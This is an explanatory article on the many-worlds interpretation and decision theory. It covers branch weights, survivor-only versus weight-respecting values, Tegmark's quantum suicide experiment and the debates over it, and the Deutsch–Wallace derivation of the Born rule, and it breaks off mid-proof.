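# Many-worlds reasoning and gambles that destroy the agent in some branches

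## Many worlds, branch weights and expected utility

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, or Everett interpretation, is the view that the quantum state of the universe never collapses, so every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. The American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed it in 1957. If the view is true, an agent who bets on a quantum event wins in some branches and loses in others. This raises a problem for decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses. How should someone who accepts the view value a bet when losing means their own death, or the end of a whole civilisation, in some of the branches? Some writers have argued that the calculation should leave out branches without survivors. Others hold that a believer in many worlds should be exactly as cautious as anyone else.

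### One spin measurement

Electrons have a property, spin, that gives one of only two results when a physicist measures it along a chosen axis: up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists write as

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

The numbers a and b are complex numbers called amplitudes, and their squared magnitudes add up to 1. The parts of a superposition can interfere, reinforcing or cancelling each other as waves do, so a superposition is more than ignorance about whether the electron is up or down.

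Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how such a state changes, and Everett (1957), in *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, began from the tension between them. Under what he called Process 2, an isolated system changes continuously and deterministically, following a wave equation. Under Process 1, an observation makes the state collapse to one definite result, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of that result's amplitude. Everett considered an isolated system that contains both the observer and the thing observed. If Process 2 governs the whole system, no collapse happens inside it; otherwise, observers and their instruments are exempt from the physics that applies to everything else. The problem is worse for the universe as a whole, because no observer is outside it. He proposed dropping Process 1 and applying Process 2 to everything, with observers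 modelled as physical machines that have memories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* works through a single measurement on this basis. An observer, J, measures an electron whose two amplitudes are both 1/√2. J is reliable: given an electron that is definitely up, J records "up", and given one that is definitely down, J records "down". Process 2 is linear, which means that the state developing out of a sum is the sum of the states developing out of its parts. So the measurement turns

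|J ready⟩ (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2

into

(|J records up⟩|up⟩ + |J records down⟩|down⟩)/√2

In a collapse theory, the state jumps at some point to one of these two terms, each with probability 1/2, and the other vanishes. Everett kept both, writing that "all elements of the superposition exist simultaneously". Each term contains an observer with a definite record. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, applies the same reasoning to a second measurement of the same particle. Each observer gets the same result as before, so to each it looks as if the state has collapsed.

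The parts of a single electron's state can interfere with each other, but the two observers do not because of decoherence, in which a system's surroundings record its state. For example, air molecules and light that bounce off an object end up in different states depending on where the object is. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, explains that once those records differ enough, interference between the parts of the superposition becomes negligible, and each part evolves almost exactly as if it were alone, in close agreement with classical physics. Saunders notes that the faint microwave radiation that fills space is enough to cause decoherence in a speck of dust.

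Branches are approximately classical histories that decoherence has separated, so that they no longer affect one another. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, regards them as real in the same way as tigers. Tigers don't appear in the equations of particle physics, but they are stable patterns in what those equations describe. Saunders compares branches to two crossing beams of light. Both beams are disturbances in one electromagnetic field, but nobody concludes that they are a single beam with no definite direction.

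Other physicists address the measurement problem without positing many worlds. In spontaneous-collapse theories, the quantum state obeys a modified equation under which it collapses by itself. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave. On either account, a quantum bet has only one outcome. An experiment could in principle distinguish many worlds from collapse, but it would have to completely undo a measurement, including the changes in the detector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) puts that far beyond foreseeable technology.

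Meanwhile physicists disagree. In 2025 the journal Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had worked with quantum mechanics and received just over 1,100 responses, which Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports in detail:

| Favoured interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen (the usual textbook approach) | 36% |
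| Epistemic (the quantum state is only information) | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | about 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, rather than adequate or useful. Because respondents chose to answer, the 15% is at best a rough guide to opinion. Still, anyone whose reasoning about a dangerous bet assumes that other branches exist is relying on a minority view that no experiment has confirmed over its rivals.

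### Weights, and the trouble with counting

The weight of a branch is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In J's measurement each outcome has a weight of 1/2, but weights need not be equal. A physicist can prepare an electron in the state

√(2/3)|up⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩

and after the measurement the branches with "up" have a combined weight of 2/3 and those with "down" a combined weight of 1/3. The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, is the rule that an outcome's probability equals its weight. It is among the best-confirmed rules in physics: over a long run of such electrons, about two-thirds of the results are "up".

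Some authors call weight "measure" or "measure of existence". The latter phrase can mislead, because people in a branch of tiny weight do not feel faint or see a dimmer world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and they cannot sense their weight at all. A choice also depends on each outcome's share of the agent's current weight, not on its absolute weight. Suppose an agent's branch has a weight of 1/3 and the agent makes a measurement with equal amplitudes. Each outcome then has a weight of 1/6 in the universe as a whole, but half of the weight that the agent started with.

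Wallace argues that branches have no definite number, so we can't ignore the weights and call the odds even because there is one "up" branch and one "down" branch. Deliberate experiments are a rare cause of branching. It also happens when radiation mutates a cell, and chaotic processes such as the weather cause it all the time by magnifying microscopic differences. None of this happens in discrete steps. A physicist who describes the world more finely will find more branches within each branch, until the description is so fine that interference is no longer negligible, which happens at no exact point. The total weight of the branches where tomorrow is sunny can still be 0.7 under any reasonable way of dividing them up. Wallace compares asking how many such branches there are to asking how many experiences someone had yesterday.

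*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) disputes this in a point-by-point reply to Wallace. One of its objections is that imprecision in how decoherence picks out branches does not show that their number is undefinable. Saunders agrees that the ordinary count fails in realistic models of measurement, but he thinks there is a better one. He divides the state into branches of equal amplitude and compares how many have each outcome. Dividing the state more finely changes the absolute numbers but not their ratios. In the example above, there are two "up" branches for every "down" branch, so his count recovers the Born rule. It does not support the even odds of the naive count, though some philosophers have still considered counting as a rule for choice.

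### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a standard account of how to choose when an act can turn out in several ways. The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Wallace (2018), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, illustrates it with a five-dollar bet on heads at even odds. With p for the probability of heads and U for utility, the agent should take the bet only if

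p × U(winning $5) + (1 − p) × U(losing $5) > U(no change)

Utilities represent an agent's preferences between gambles. If the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 100, an outcome has a utility of 80 when the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and taking an 80% chance of the best outcome with a 20% chance of the worst. Utility is different from money, so a person can sensibly refuse to stake their house on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a vast fortune, even when the average payoff in dollars favours the bet.

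The two fixed points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Adding 1,000 to every utility raises the value of every act by 1,000, so it changes no choice, and neither does doubling every utility. A utility of 0 therefore does not mean "no value" in an absolute sense. Only the differences between utilities, compared with one another, reflect the agent's preferences.

Decision theorists use representation theorems to justify maximising expected utility rather than, say, the value of the worst outcome. If an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of bets meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities. The theorems don't determine which set, so someone who gives a fair-looking coin a 99% chance of landing heads violates none of the conditions. To rule that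 out, most decision theorists add a postulate that beliefs should match objective chances where the agent knows them.

All this seems to carry over easily to a quantum gamble, a bet whose outcomes occur in branches of known weight. A spin measurement replaces the coin toss, and branch weights replace probabilities. An agent who makes these substitutions will choose exactly as someone who believes in wave function collapse would.

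### The probability problem

The substitution needs a justification because the weights in Everett's picture are not obviously probabilities. Ordinarily, assigning a probability of 2/3 to "up" goes with not knowing whether "up" will happen. An Everettian who knows the quantum state knows that both "up" and "down" will happen, each observed by a successor who remembers setting up the experiment. No further fact about the outcome is hidden. Wallace separates two difficulties. The first is how talk of probability can make sense when every outcome occurs. The second is why, if it does, the probabilities should equal the squared magnitudes rather than some other numbers.

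Everett proved that, as measurements accumulate, the branches whose records agree closely with the Born rule come to hold nearly all of the weight. Branches whose records deviate widely from the rule also exist, but their combined weight shrinks towards zero. This makes such records improbable only if low weight means low probability, which is the point in dispute. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, still lists this problem among the drawbacks of many worlds.

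One response is that an agent can be uncertain, after the measurement, about which branch they are in. In a thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to room A or room B depending on the result of a quantum measurement. On waking, with eyes still closed, each successor can reasonably wonder which room they are in. The entry's author, the physicist Lev Vaidman, postulates that they should assign each room a probability proportional to the weight of its branch. From this he draws a principle for action, that people should care about their successors' worlds in proportion to those worlds' weights. The argument assumes that a successor wakes up in each room. If the agent is dead in one set of branches, no successor there can be uncertain, so the thought experiment doesn't directly show how much those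 branches matter.

A different response does not appeal to uncertainty. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, describes an agent who knows that several successors will exist and has to balance their interests, much as a parent does with several children. The weights measure how much each successor's fate should count. David Deutsch and Wallace have tried to prove from principles of rational choice that the weights must play this role. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these responses succeeds.

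### The standing example

The discussion from here on uses one quantum gamble as its example. An agent who declines it gets an outcome worth 80 in every branch. An agent who accepts it gets an outcome worth 100 in branches with a total weight of 0.5. In the remaining branches the agent is destroyed, which is worth 0.

Summing over all branches in proportion to weight gives

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

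which is less than 80, so the agent should decline. An agent who reasons like this has weight-respecting values. Such an agent does not refuse every danger. If survival has a weight of w, accepting is worth 100w, and this overtakes 80 once w is greater than 0.8. At a survival weight of 2/3 the gamble is worth about 67 and the agent declines. At 0.9 it is worth 90 and the agent accepts, as people accept some risk in surgery for the sake of a better life afterwards.

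An agent with survivor-only values leaves out the branches where they are dead and averages over the others:

(0.5 × 100) / 0.5 = 100

That is more than 80, so this agent accepts. The weight of survival cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The result is 100 whether that weight is 0.5 or one in a million, so the agent accepts however small the weight is.

The disagreement does not depend on assigning destruction a utility of 0. If 1,000 is added to every utility, declining is worth 1,080, while accepting is worth 1,050 by the weighted sum and 1,100 by the survivors' average. The weighted sum therefore still favors declining, and the survivors' average still favors accepting. The agent who counts only survivors also still cares about death in an ordinary gamble, where only one outcome happens. By the definition of utility, the safe option's original value of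 80 means that the agent would want at least an 80% chance of survival before giving it up in such a gamble. The same agent drops that demand when the danger lies in other branches.

Wallace presents the reasoning behind the second calculation as a puzzle that physicists had long discussed informally. Every successor the agent will have gets the prize, so a purely selfish agent has no successor who loses by accepting. He was sceptical, and pointed out that the argument only works if losing means instant annihilation and the agent cares about nothing except their own feelings. Real dangers can injure people without killing them, and people who die leave others to grieve. The argument therefore gives nobody a reason to risk their life, even if many worlds is true and it is legitimate to leave out the branches where the agent dies.

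The problem about value remains. The two agents in the example accept the same physics, assign the same weights and agree on what each outcome is worth, but they disagree about which of the two calculations is right.

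## 1957 to 1998: the quantum suicide argument and what a survivor could learn

The reasoning behind survivor-only values comes from a thought experiment that physicists call quantum suicide, in which an experimenter's life depends on a series of quantum events. Everett wrote nothing about it, and his biographers disagree about what he thought in private. Shikhovtsev and Ford (2003), in *Biographical sketch of Hugh Everett III*, report that he firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality, because at each branching his consciousness would follow whatever path did not lead to death. Peter Byrne, who wrote a biography of Everett and Scientific American's *The Many Worlds of Hugh Everett*, says that Everett talked privately about playing Russian roulette and surviving in the winning branch. But Byrne doubts that Everett believed in such immortality, since it guarantees only that most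 of a person's copies will die.

In 1986, the physicist Euan Squires noted in print that, if many worlds is true, someone playing a quantum version of Russian roulette should always expect to survive, because nobody can observe their own instant death. The roboticist Hans Moravec published the same idea independently in 1987, as did Bruno Marchal in 1988. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) traces a related idea to the nineteenth-century doctrine of eternal return, which holds that every arrangement of matter recurs in infinite time. Some of those recurrences would match a person's life up to the moment of death and then continue differently.

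### Tegmark's experiment

The physicist Max Tegmark gave the best-known version in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Tegmark, 1997), a paper that circulated in 1997 and appeared in a journal in 1998. He wanted an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from collapse with existing technology, and could think of only one. He imagined a device that measures the spin of a particle whose amplitudes for "up" and "down" are both 1/√2. The device only clicks if the result is "up", but kills anyone in its path if the result is "down".

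An assistant first runs the device ten times with nobody in danger, and every interpretation predicts an irregular mixture of the two results. The experimenter then puts herself in danger for ten more runs. If measurements cause collapse, she should expect to hear perhaps a click or two, and then nothing. If many worlds is true, the first run produces the state

(|up⟩|experimenter alive⟩ + |down⟩|experimenter dead⟩)/√2

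The experimenter has experiences in only one of these terms, the one in which she has heard a click. The same is true of each later run. Tegmark concluded that she is certain to hear ten clicks and can then rule out collapse at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. But she could never convince anyone else. The assistant is present in all the branches and sees her die in branches with 1,023/1,024 of the weight.

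The argument has these steps:

1. Every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch.
2. The danger depends on quantum events, so after any number of rounds there is a branch in which the experimenter is alive and unhurt.
3. In the other branches she dies before she can perceive the result, and she experiences nothing afterwards.
4. She should expect whatever her successors will experience.
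5. Therefore she should expect to survive every round.
6. If measurements cause collapse, her chance of surviving n rounds is only 1 in 2ⁿ.
7. Therefore, if she survives many rounds, she has strong evidence for many worlds.

Step 5 is about what to expect before the experiment, and step 7 is about what a survivor could learn from it. Philosophers have attacked step 5 mainly through step 4, which bears on whether branches without survivors should count in a choice. Step 7 would matter even to someone who would never take part, because it implies that a person could have evidence for many worlds that no bystander shares.

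### Why real dangers do not fit

After popular articles about the experiment brought him a lot of correspondence, Tegmark posted a cautionary note on his website, which Bruce (2004) reproduces in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*. The note gives three conditions for the experiment. The random event must be quantum, so that the person really enters a superposition of dead and alive. Death or unconsciousness must come before the person could become aware of the result, since otherwise some successor knows for a moment that they are about to die. And death must be virtually certain, with almost no chance of mere injury. Tegmark wrote that most accidents and common causes of death clearly do not meet all three conditions.

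Bruce thinks the first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because chaotic processes magnify quantum differences until they determine everyday outcomes, such as which balls a lottery machine draws. He agrees entirely with the condition about injury. Suppose the good outcome has a weight of one in 100 million, and the person is injured rather than killed in 1% of the remaining weight. Injured survivors would outweigh unharmed winners by a million to one, so even someone who ignored every branch in which they die would have to expect injury.

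Some writers have extended the argument to every cause of death and called the result quantum immortality. They reason that some branch always contains an escape, however unlikely. Tegmark replied that consciousness usually fades continuously. A person can't experience a branch in which they are wholly absent, but they can experience one in which their thoughts slow down and their memory fails, and such branches can lead gradually to no consciousness at all. Wallace similarly argued that consciousness presumably depends on a large group of neurons rather than a single point in the brain, so it can dwindle as parts of the group stop working. The argument for quantum immortality depends on an abrupt change from full consciousness to death, which doesn't happen in ordinary dying.

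Turchin takes quantum immortality more seriously than most writers, but he warns that it is not an argument for suicide. He says that if the idea were true, a suicide attempt would probably leave the person alive and seriously injured, which makes quantum immortality one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

### Survival as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For two rival hypotheses it takes the form

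new odds = old odds × P(evidence given many worlds) / P(evidence given collapse)

On Tegmark's reasoning, the probability of surviving n rounds is 1 if many worlds is true and 1/2ⁿ if collapse is true. Survival therefore multiplies the odds in favor of many worlds by 2ⁿ, or 1,024 after ten rounds. An experimenter who initially gave many worlds a 1% chance would go from odds of 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. Tegmark's figure of 99.9% is the probability that she would have died by then if collapse were true. It matches her final confidence in many worlds only if she initially thought the two hypotheses about equally likely.

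Everything depends on how she describes her evidence:

| What the experimenter takes as her evidence | Probability given many worlds | Probability given collapse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some successor of hers survived n rounds | 1 | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| She herself is the one who survived n rounds | 1/2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ | 1 |
| She survived, given that she is alive to ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The philosopher David Papineau holds that "I survived" is the right description of the evidence and that it is equally probable on both hypotheses. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the evidence makes no difference. Papineau (2004), *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, a reply to a lecture by the philosopher David Lewis, argues that many worlds guarantees that someone will survive, but not that the survivor will be "me", just as it doesn't guarantee that I will be the one who sees "up" in a harmless measurement.

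A case with nobody in danger makes this persuasive. Suppose a physicist measures ten electrons and gets "up" every time. If many worlds is true, some successor of the physicist was certain to see that. But some successor was also certain to see each of the other 1,023 sequences, so if "someone saw this" counted as the evidence, every possible result would support many worlds by the same factor of 1,024. Turchin cites a more general version of the point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a large enough universe, some observer makes each possible observation, so if "somebody observes this" were all that anyone could learn, no observation could count for or against a theory.

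The third description in the table also gives a ratio of 1, but for a worse reason. It takes for granted that the experimenter is alive, on the grounds that she could not consider the question otherwise. She could then learn nothing from her survival, not even that the device is broken. But someone who survives ten supposedly deadly rounds unharmed has an obvious reason to suspect a fault, whatever they think about quantum mechanics.

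### The parallel with fine-tuning

O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that Papineau's reply has more drawbacks than it seems to. His first argument is that the reply has the same structure as a disputed objection in cosmology. Several constants of physics appear to be fine-tuned for life, meaning almost any significant change to them would have left a universe without life. Some philosophers explain this by proposing a multiverse. If there are enough universes with different constants, some will allow life by chance, and observers can only find themselves in one of those.

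The philosopher Roger White objects that a multiverse makes it likely that some universe allows life, but no more likely that this universe does. We have observed that this one does, so he argues that the multiverse doesn't explain our observation. Papineau makes the same complaint about quantum suicide, with "I" in place of "this universe".

O'Brien argues that anyone who accepts Papineau's argument should also accept White's, which many defenders of many worlds would rather not do. He cites remarks by Wallace, Papineau and the physicist Sean Carroll suggesting that all three consider the multiverse a viable explanation of fine-tuning. Baxter (2026) uses the same pattern of reasoning in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, arguing that if life is extremely rare among possible histories, its existence is surprising if only one history is real but not if many are. White's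 objection would apply here too, because Baxter infers how many histories there are from the fact that some history contains life.

A natural reply on Papineau's behalf is that the experimenter existed before the experiment, so she can take her own existence as given and ask how likely she was to survive. Nobody existed before the constants of physics took their values to ask how this universe would turn out. O'Brien answers that White's defenders also treat the universe's existence as background knowledge. He thinks the move depends in both cases on picking out a particular individual and asking what would happen to it, which is harder than it seems when individuals branch.

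### Who "I" refers to

O'Brien's second argument concerns that difficulty. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, what matters is psychological continuity, meaning the links of memory, character and intention between a person at one time and a person at another. When a person divides, no deeper fact determines which successor is the original. After an ordinary spin measurement there are two successors, and each learns something by discovering whether they are the one who saw "up" or the one who saw "down". After quantum suicide there is one successor, and when she says "I survived", "I" can only refer to the survivor, so she is saying that the survivor survived. Her only evidence is that someone survived, which was certain under many-worlds.

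David Lewis's account of identity suits Papineau better. On this view, a person who seems to divide was two people all along, exactly alike until the measurement. One was always going to live and the other to die, and neither could tell which she was. The survivor of one round then learns that she was the one who would live, which had a probability of 1/2 whether or not many worlds is true. But Lewis's account requires some fact about who a person is beyond all the physical and psychological facts. O'Brien thinks that defenders of many worlds who want their theory to contain little besides a quantum state can't easily accept such a fact. Carroll rejects any "mystical essence" of a person, and Wallace tentatively concludes that there may be no fact about which account of identity is correct.

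O'Brien says only that Papineau's position has this drawback, not that it is untenable. O'Brien's argument works only if death and branching happen at exactly the same time. If death comes even slightly later, several successors briefly exist without knowing which branch they are in, like Vaidman's sleepers before they open their eyes. A survivor can then say, without appealing to mysterious facts about identity, that she might have been one of the others. O'Brien replies that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether such a gap exists, and he limits his claim to cases without one. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark's device does not qualify because it acts shortly after the measurement, too quickly for the experimenter to notice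 but not instantaneously.

Papineau's conclusion also seems to have support that does not depend on Lewis's account of identity. Anyone who believes in many worlds has to test quantum mechanics against ordinary experiments, usually by applying the Born rule to the observed record. Ten clicks in a row have a weight of 1/1,024, and calculating that weight does not require a theory of personal identity. An opponent has to say that the method stops working when the other branches contain nobody to observe a different result. That position is coherent, but it makes an exception to the rule physicists used to get their evidence for quantum mechanics.

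Tegmark later changed his mind for a related reason. He now thinks an experimenter should expect only the ordinary chance of survival, because the survivor's branch has far less weight than the branch in which she set up the experiment, and a person is less likely to find themselves in a branch with less weight. If he is right, hearing ten clicks is as improbable under many worlds as under collapse, so his original test fails. Paul Almond has also argued that no number of survivals could prove many worlds. Wallace considers the issue idle because this is only a thought experiment and nobody has such evidence to interpret.

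### Coins and a digit of pi

*Quantum Immortality*, by Miller and Turchin, describes a puzzle that poses a problem for anyone who is certain of surviving. Before going to sleep, a person guesses the tenth digit of pi, which they don't know. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. The person wakes up only if the guess was right, all seven coins landed heads, or both. The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128. The puzzle is which explanation the person should favour if they wake up.

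The two chances work differently in a branching world. All-heads occurs in some branches whatever happens, with a total weight of 1/128. The digit of pi is the same in every branch, so if the guess is wrong, it is wrong everywhere. By the ordinary calculation, the probability that the guess was right, given that the person wakes, is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.93

Someone who expects death with its ordinary probability has no difficulty with this. They go to sleep 10% confident in their guess, with about an 11% chance of waking. If they wake, their confidence rises to 93%, and the large chance of never waking balances that rise. A believer in quantum immortality is sure they will wake, so nothing balances the rise. They know that on waking they will be 93% confident in the guess, so it seems they should already be 93% confident before going to sleep, although they have learned nothing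 about pi.

One way to resolve this is to follow the person's possible paths through the night. There is a 90% chance that the guess is wrong, but the believer is still certain to survive then because of the coins. So the guess keeps its original 10% chance of being right, and the believer should expect to wake up having been saved by the coins. Miller and Turchin point out that this conflicts with the view from outside, from which more than nine in ten survivors guessed correctly. They consider giving up on such probabilities altogether, or accepting that the believer really can predict the digit. They also take seriously a stranger idea, that events which will help a person survive in the future might be more likely to occur in the present, but they concede that they have not shown how this could work.

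They devised the puzzle with artificial intelligence in mind. The correct guess stands for the possibility that people who expect AI to destroy humanity are wrong about the danger, and the coins stand for the possibility that they are right but humanity gets very lucky.

### The next gamble

The digit of pi determines how dangerous the night is. If the guess is right, the person survives in every branch, and if it is wrong, they survive only in branches with 1/128 of the total weight. The puzzle therefore tests what someone can learn about danger from having survived it. Suppose the survivor must spend a second night under the same conditions, with the same guess. The ordinary calculation gives about a 93% chance of surviving it. Someone who followed the paths, and so still gives the guess a 10% chance of being right, should put the weight of survival at only about 11%.

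To compare the two answers, imagine ten people who each guess a different digit. One is right and survives in all of the weight. The other nine each survive in 1/128 of it, about 0.07 in total. Counted by weight, 93% of those who wake guessed correctly and will be safe the next night too. Someone who treated survival as certain from the start misses this evidence, because they expected to wake in some branch however dangerous the night was and so can't learn from waking how dangerous it was.

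The situation is different when the agent already knows the weights. In the standing example, survival has a weight of 0.5. An agent who has survived that gamble ten times is in a branch with 1/1,024 of the original weight, but half of that weight will still go to destruction if they accept again. Papineau argues in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* that a survivor can be 100% sure of having survived once the gamble is over, but that this doesn't mean they should have been 100% sure when deciding whether to take it. Milan Ćirković likewise concludes in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) that, even if Everett was right, confidence in surviving can coherently match the objective chance.

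Bruce uses sturgeon to show how little a perfect record can mean. A sturgeon lays hundreds of thousands of eggs, and on average only two of the young live to breed. Every larva has millions of years of ancestors, none of which was eaten before it bred, yet most larvae die within hours. The larvae about to be eaten have the same unbroken record as the rest, so it can't be used to tell which are safe.

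In practice, an agent would seldom know the weights for certain. Suppose the experimenter starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the device has a fault and can't hurt anyone. A working device would leave her alive after ten rounds in only 1/1,024 of the weight, while a faulty one would leave her alive in all of it. Ten survivals therefore raise the chance of a fault to about one half, and the chance of surviving an eleventh round to about three quarters. Her chance of survival rises only because the device may never have been dangerous. In Tegmark's version, the experimenter sometimes steps out of the way and hears the device go off, which rules out a fault, so her chance of surviving the eleventh round is still one half.

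## 1999 to 2012: Deutsch and Wallace derive ordinary caution

Saying that the experimenter has a one-half chance of surviving another round treats a branch weight as a probability, and an Everettian needs a reason to do that. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed early on that infinitely many identical universes exist and that a measurement divides them in proportion to the weights. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) explains that the only reason to divide them this way was that it gave the Born rule. Deutsch responded by turning to decision theory. Wallace then developed the idea so extensively that philosophers now call it the Deutsch–Wallace argument.

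Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, imagined a player who knows the quantum state of a system and will receive a payoff that depends on the result of measuring it. The value of such a game is the guaranteed payoff that the player would consider equally good. Deutsch wanted to prove that a rational player values the game at its weighted average, so he could not assume that rational players maximise expected utility. He removed everything to do with probability from decision theory and kept a few rules about values:

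- A player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Receiving two payoffs one after the other is worth the sum of the two.
- Replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the value of the whole game unchanged.
- If two players take opposite sides of a game, so that one pays whatever the other receives, the values of the two sides add up to zero.

Suppose an electron has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down", and the player gets 100 for "up" and 0 for "down". Let V be the value of this game. If the player also has to hand over 100 whatever happens, the payoffs become 0 for "up" and −100 for "down", and the value falls to V − 100. If the player instead acts as the banker in the original game, the payoffs are −100 for "up" and 0 for "down", and the value is −V. Both of these altered games pay 0 in one half of the weight and −100 in the other half. Deutsch treated them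 as the same game, which gives

V − 100 = −V

and so V = 50. The player values the game at the average of its payoffs, although no step mentioned a probability. Deutsch described this as deriving a "tends to" from a "does".

He extended the result to any number of equal amplitudes by putting games inside games. For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, he added a second system that divides the 2/3 result into two equal parts, leaving three parts of equal amplitude. Weights that are not fractions can be approximated as closely as needed by fractions.

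Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, thought this attack had been influential but had missed that Deutsch assumed many worlds from the start without making it clear. Wallace accepted that the proof is suspect in a collapse theory, but questioned whether the criticism still works once many worlds is an explicit premise. He rebuilt the proof on that basis and added three variants.

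Wallace also identified a premise that Deutsch had left unstated and named it measurement neutrality. It holds that a player does not care how a physicist carries out a measurement, as long as the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. Wallace's 2003 and 2007 versions openly rely on this premise. His formal proof of 2009, which he restated in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*, derives it from other axioms.

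### The ten axioms

The agent in the 2009 proof believes in many worlds and knows the weights. An act is anything that can happen to the agent's branch, such as a measurement and the payments that follow it. A macrostate is a group of quantum states that look the same on a large scale. A reward is a group of macrostates among which the agent has no preference. For example, someone who receives a million dollars doesn't care what colour the cheque is. Wallace's first four axioms concern which acts are available, and the other six concern the agent's preferences.

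| Axiom | What it requires | Wallace's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | In any situation, some act gives all of the agent's future selves any chosen reward. | Someone can always hand over an envelope of cash. |
| Branching availability | For any positive weights that add up to 1, some act divides the agent's branch into branches with those weights. | Physicists can prepare quantum systems in any state. |
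| Erasure | If two states carry the same reward, there are acts that turn both into exactly the same quantum state. | The agent can throw away the equipment without recording the result. |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts that are close enough to it. | No physical agent has perfectly precise control. |
| Ordering | The agent can rank all available acts consistently. | In general, nobody can form and act on preferences that violate this. |
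| Diachronic consistency | If the agent's future self in every branch will prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now. | Plans take time, so conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves makes action impossible. |
| Microstate indifference | The agent does not care which exact quantum state occurs within a macrostate. | An agent who did care would need narrower macrostates, and nobody can control such details anyway. |
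| Branching indifference | The agent does not care about branching that leaves everyone's reward the same. | Branching is constant and uncontrollable, and branches have no definite number. |
| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce. | What an act would have done to some other state makes no difference to the agent. |
| Solution continuity | If the agent prefers one act to another, small enough changes to either act do not alter the preference. | No physical agent can make infinitely fine distinctions. |

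The erasure axiom is stronger than it seems, because it requires two states to end up identical in every microscopic detail even if they start with records of different measurement results. Wallace reasons that an agent who discards the equipment can't control exactly which state results. If any such erasure counts as available, then all of them should, and some pair of them will match.

Wallace's longest defence is of diachronic consistency. He accepts that people sometimes expect to disagree with their future selves, as when someone asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine, but he regards these cases as isolated exceptions to general agreement. He also considers a person who makes a copy of themselves, sends the copy to do a dangerous job and takes steps to stop it from backing out. If branching were that rare, he says, such behaviour might be callous but would not be irrational.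 But he estimates that people branch trillions of times a second, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and argues that someone who was in conflict with their successors every time could not act at all.

The case for branching indifference is similar. Nobody can act on a preference about branching, because nobody can count or control the branches. A sceptic in Wallace's paper asks why a rational strategy has to be one that anybody could follow. Wallace replies that if it didn't, the rational strategy for a trader would be to buy only shares that are going to rise.

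State supervenience also means that a long series of measurements can count as a single act in the proof if both produce the same final state. Wallace argues that dividing a process into separate steps is as arbitrary as dividing the quantum state into a precise number of branches.

### The proof

Suppose again that an electron has equal amplitudes. Act A gives the agent a prize if the result is "up", and act B gives the same prize if it is "down". They produce the states

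A: (|up⟩|prize⟩ + |down⟩|no prize⟩)/√2

B: (|up⟩|no prize⟩ + |down⟩|prize⟩)/√2

The agent's successors then erase the record of the spin, keeping only the prize or the lack of one. If |0⟩ and |0′⟩ stand for what remains of the record in the two branches, both acts now lead to

(|0⟩|prize⟩ + |0′⟩|no prize⟩)/√2

The erasure changes nobody's reward, so by branching indifference the successors don't mind it. By diachronic consistency, the agent is then indifferent between A alone and A with erasure, and likewise for B. A with erasure and B with erasure end in the same state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between those too. By ordering, the agent must therefore be indifferent between A and B. If the amplitudes were unequal, the larger one would belong to the prize in one final state and to the lack of a prize in the other, so the states would differ and the argument would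 fail.

The next step deals with unequal weights. Act C gives a prize in branches with a weight of 2/3 and nothing in the remaining 1/3. Act D uses a measurement with three results, each with a weight of 1/3, and gives the prize for two of them. After act C, the successor who has the prize can make another measurement with equal amplitudes. This divides the weight of 2/3 into two branches of 1/3 each:

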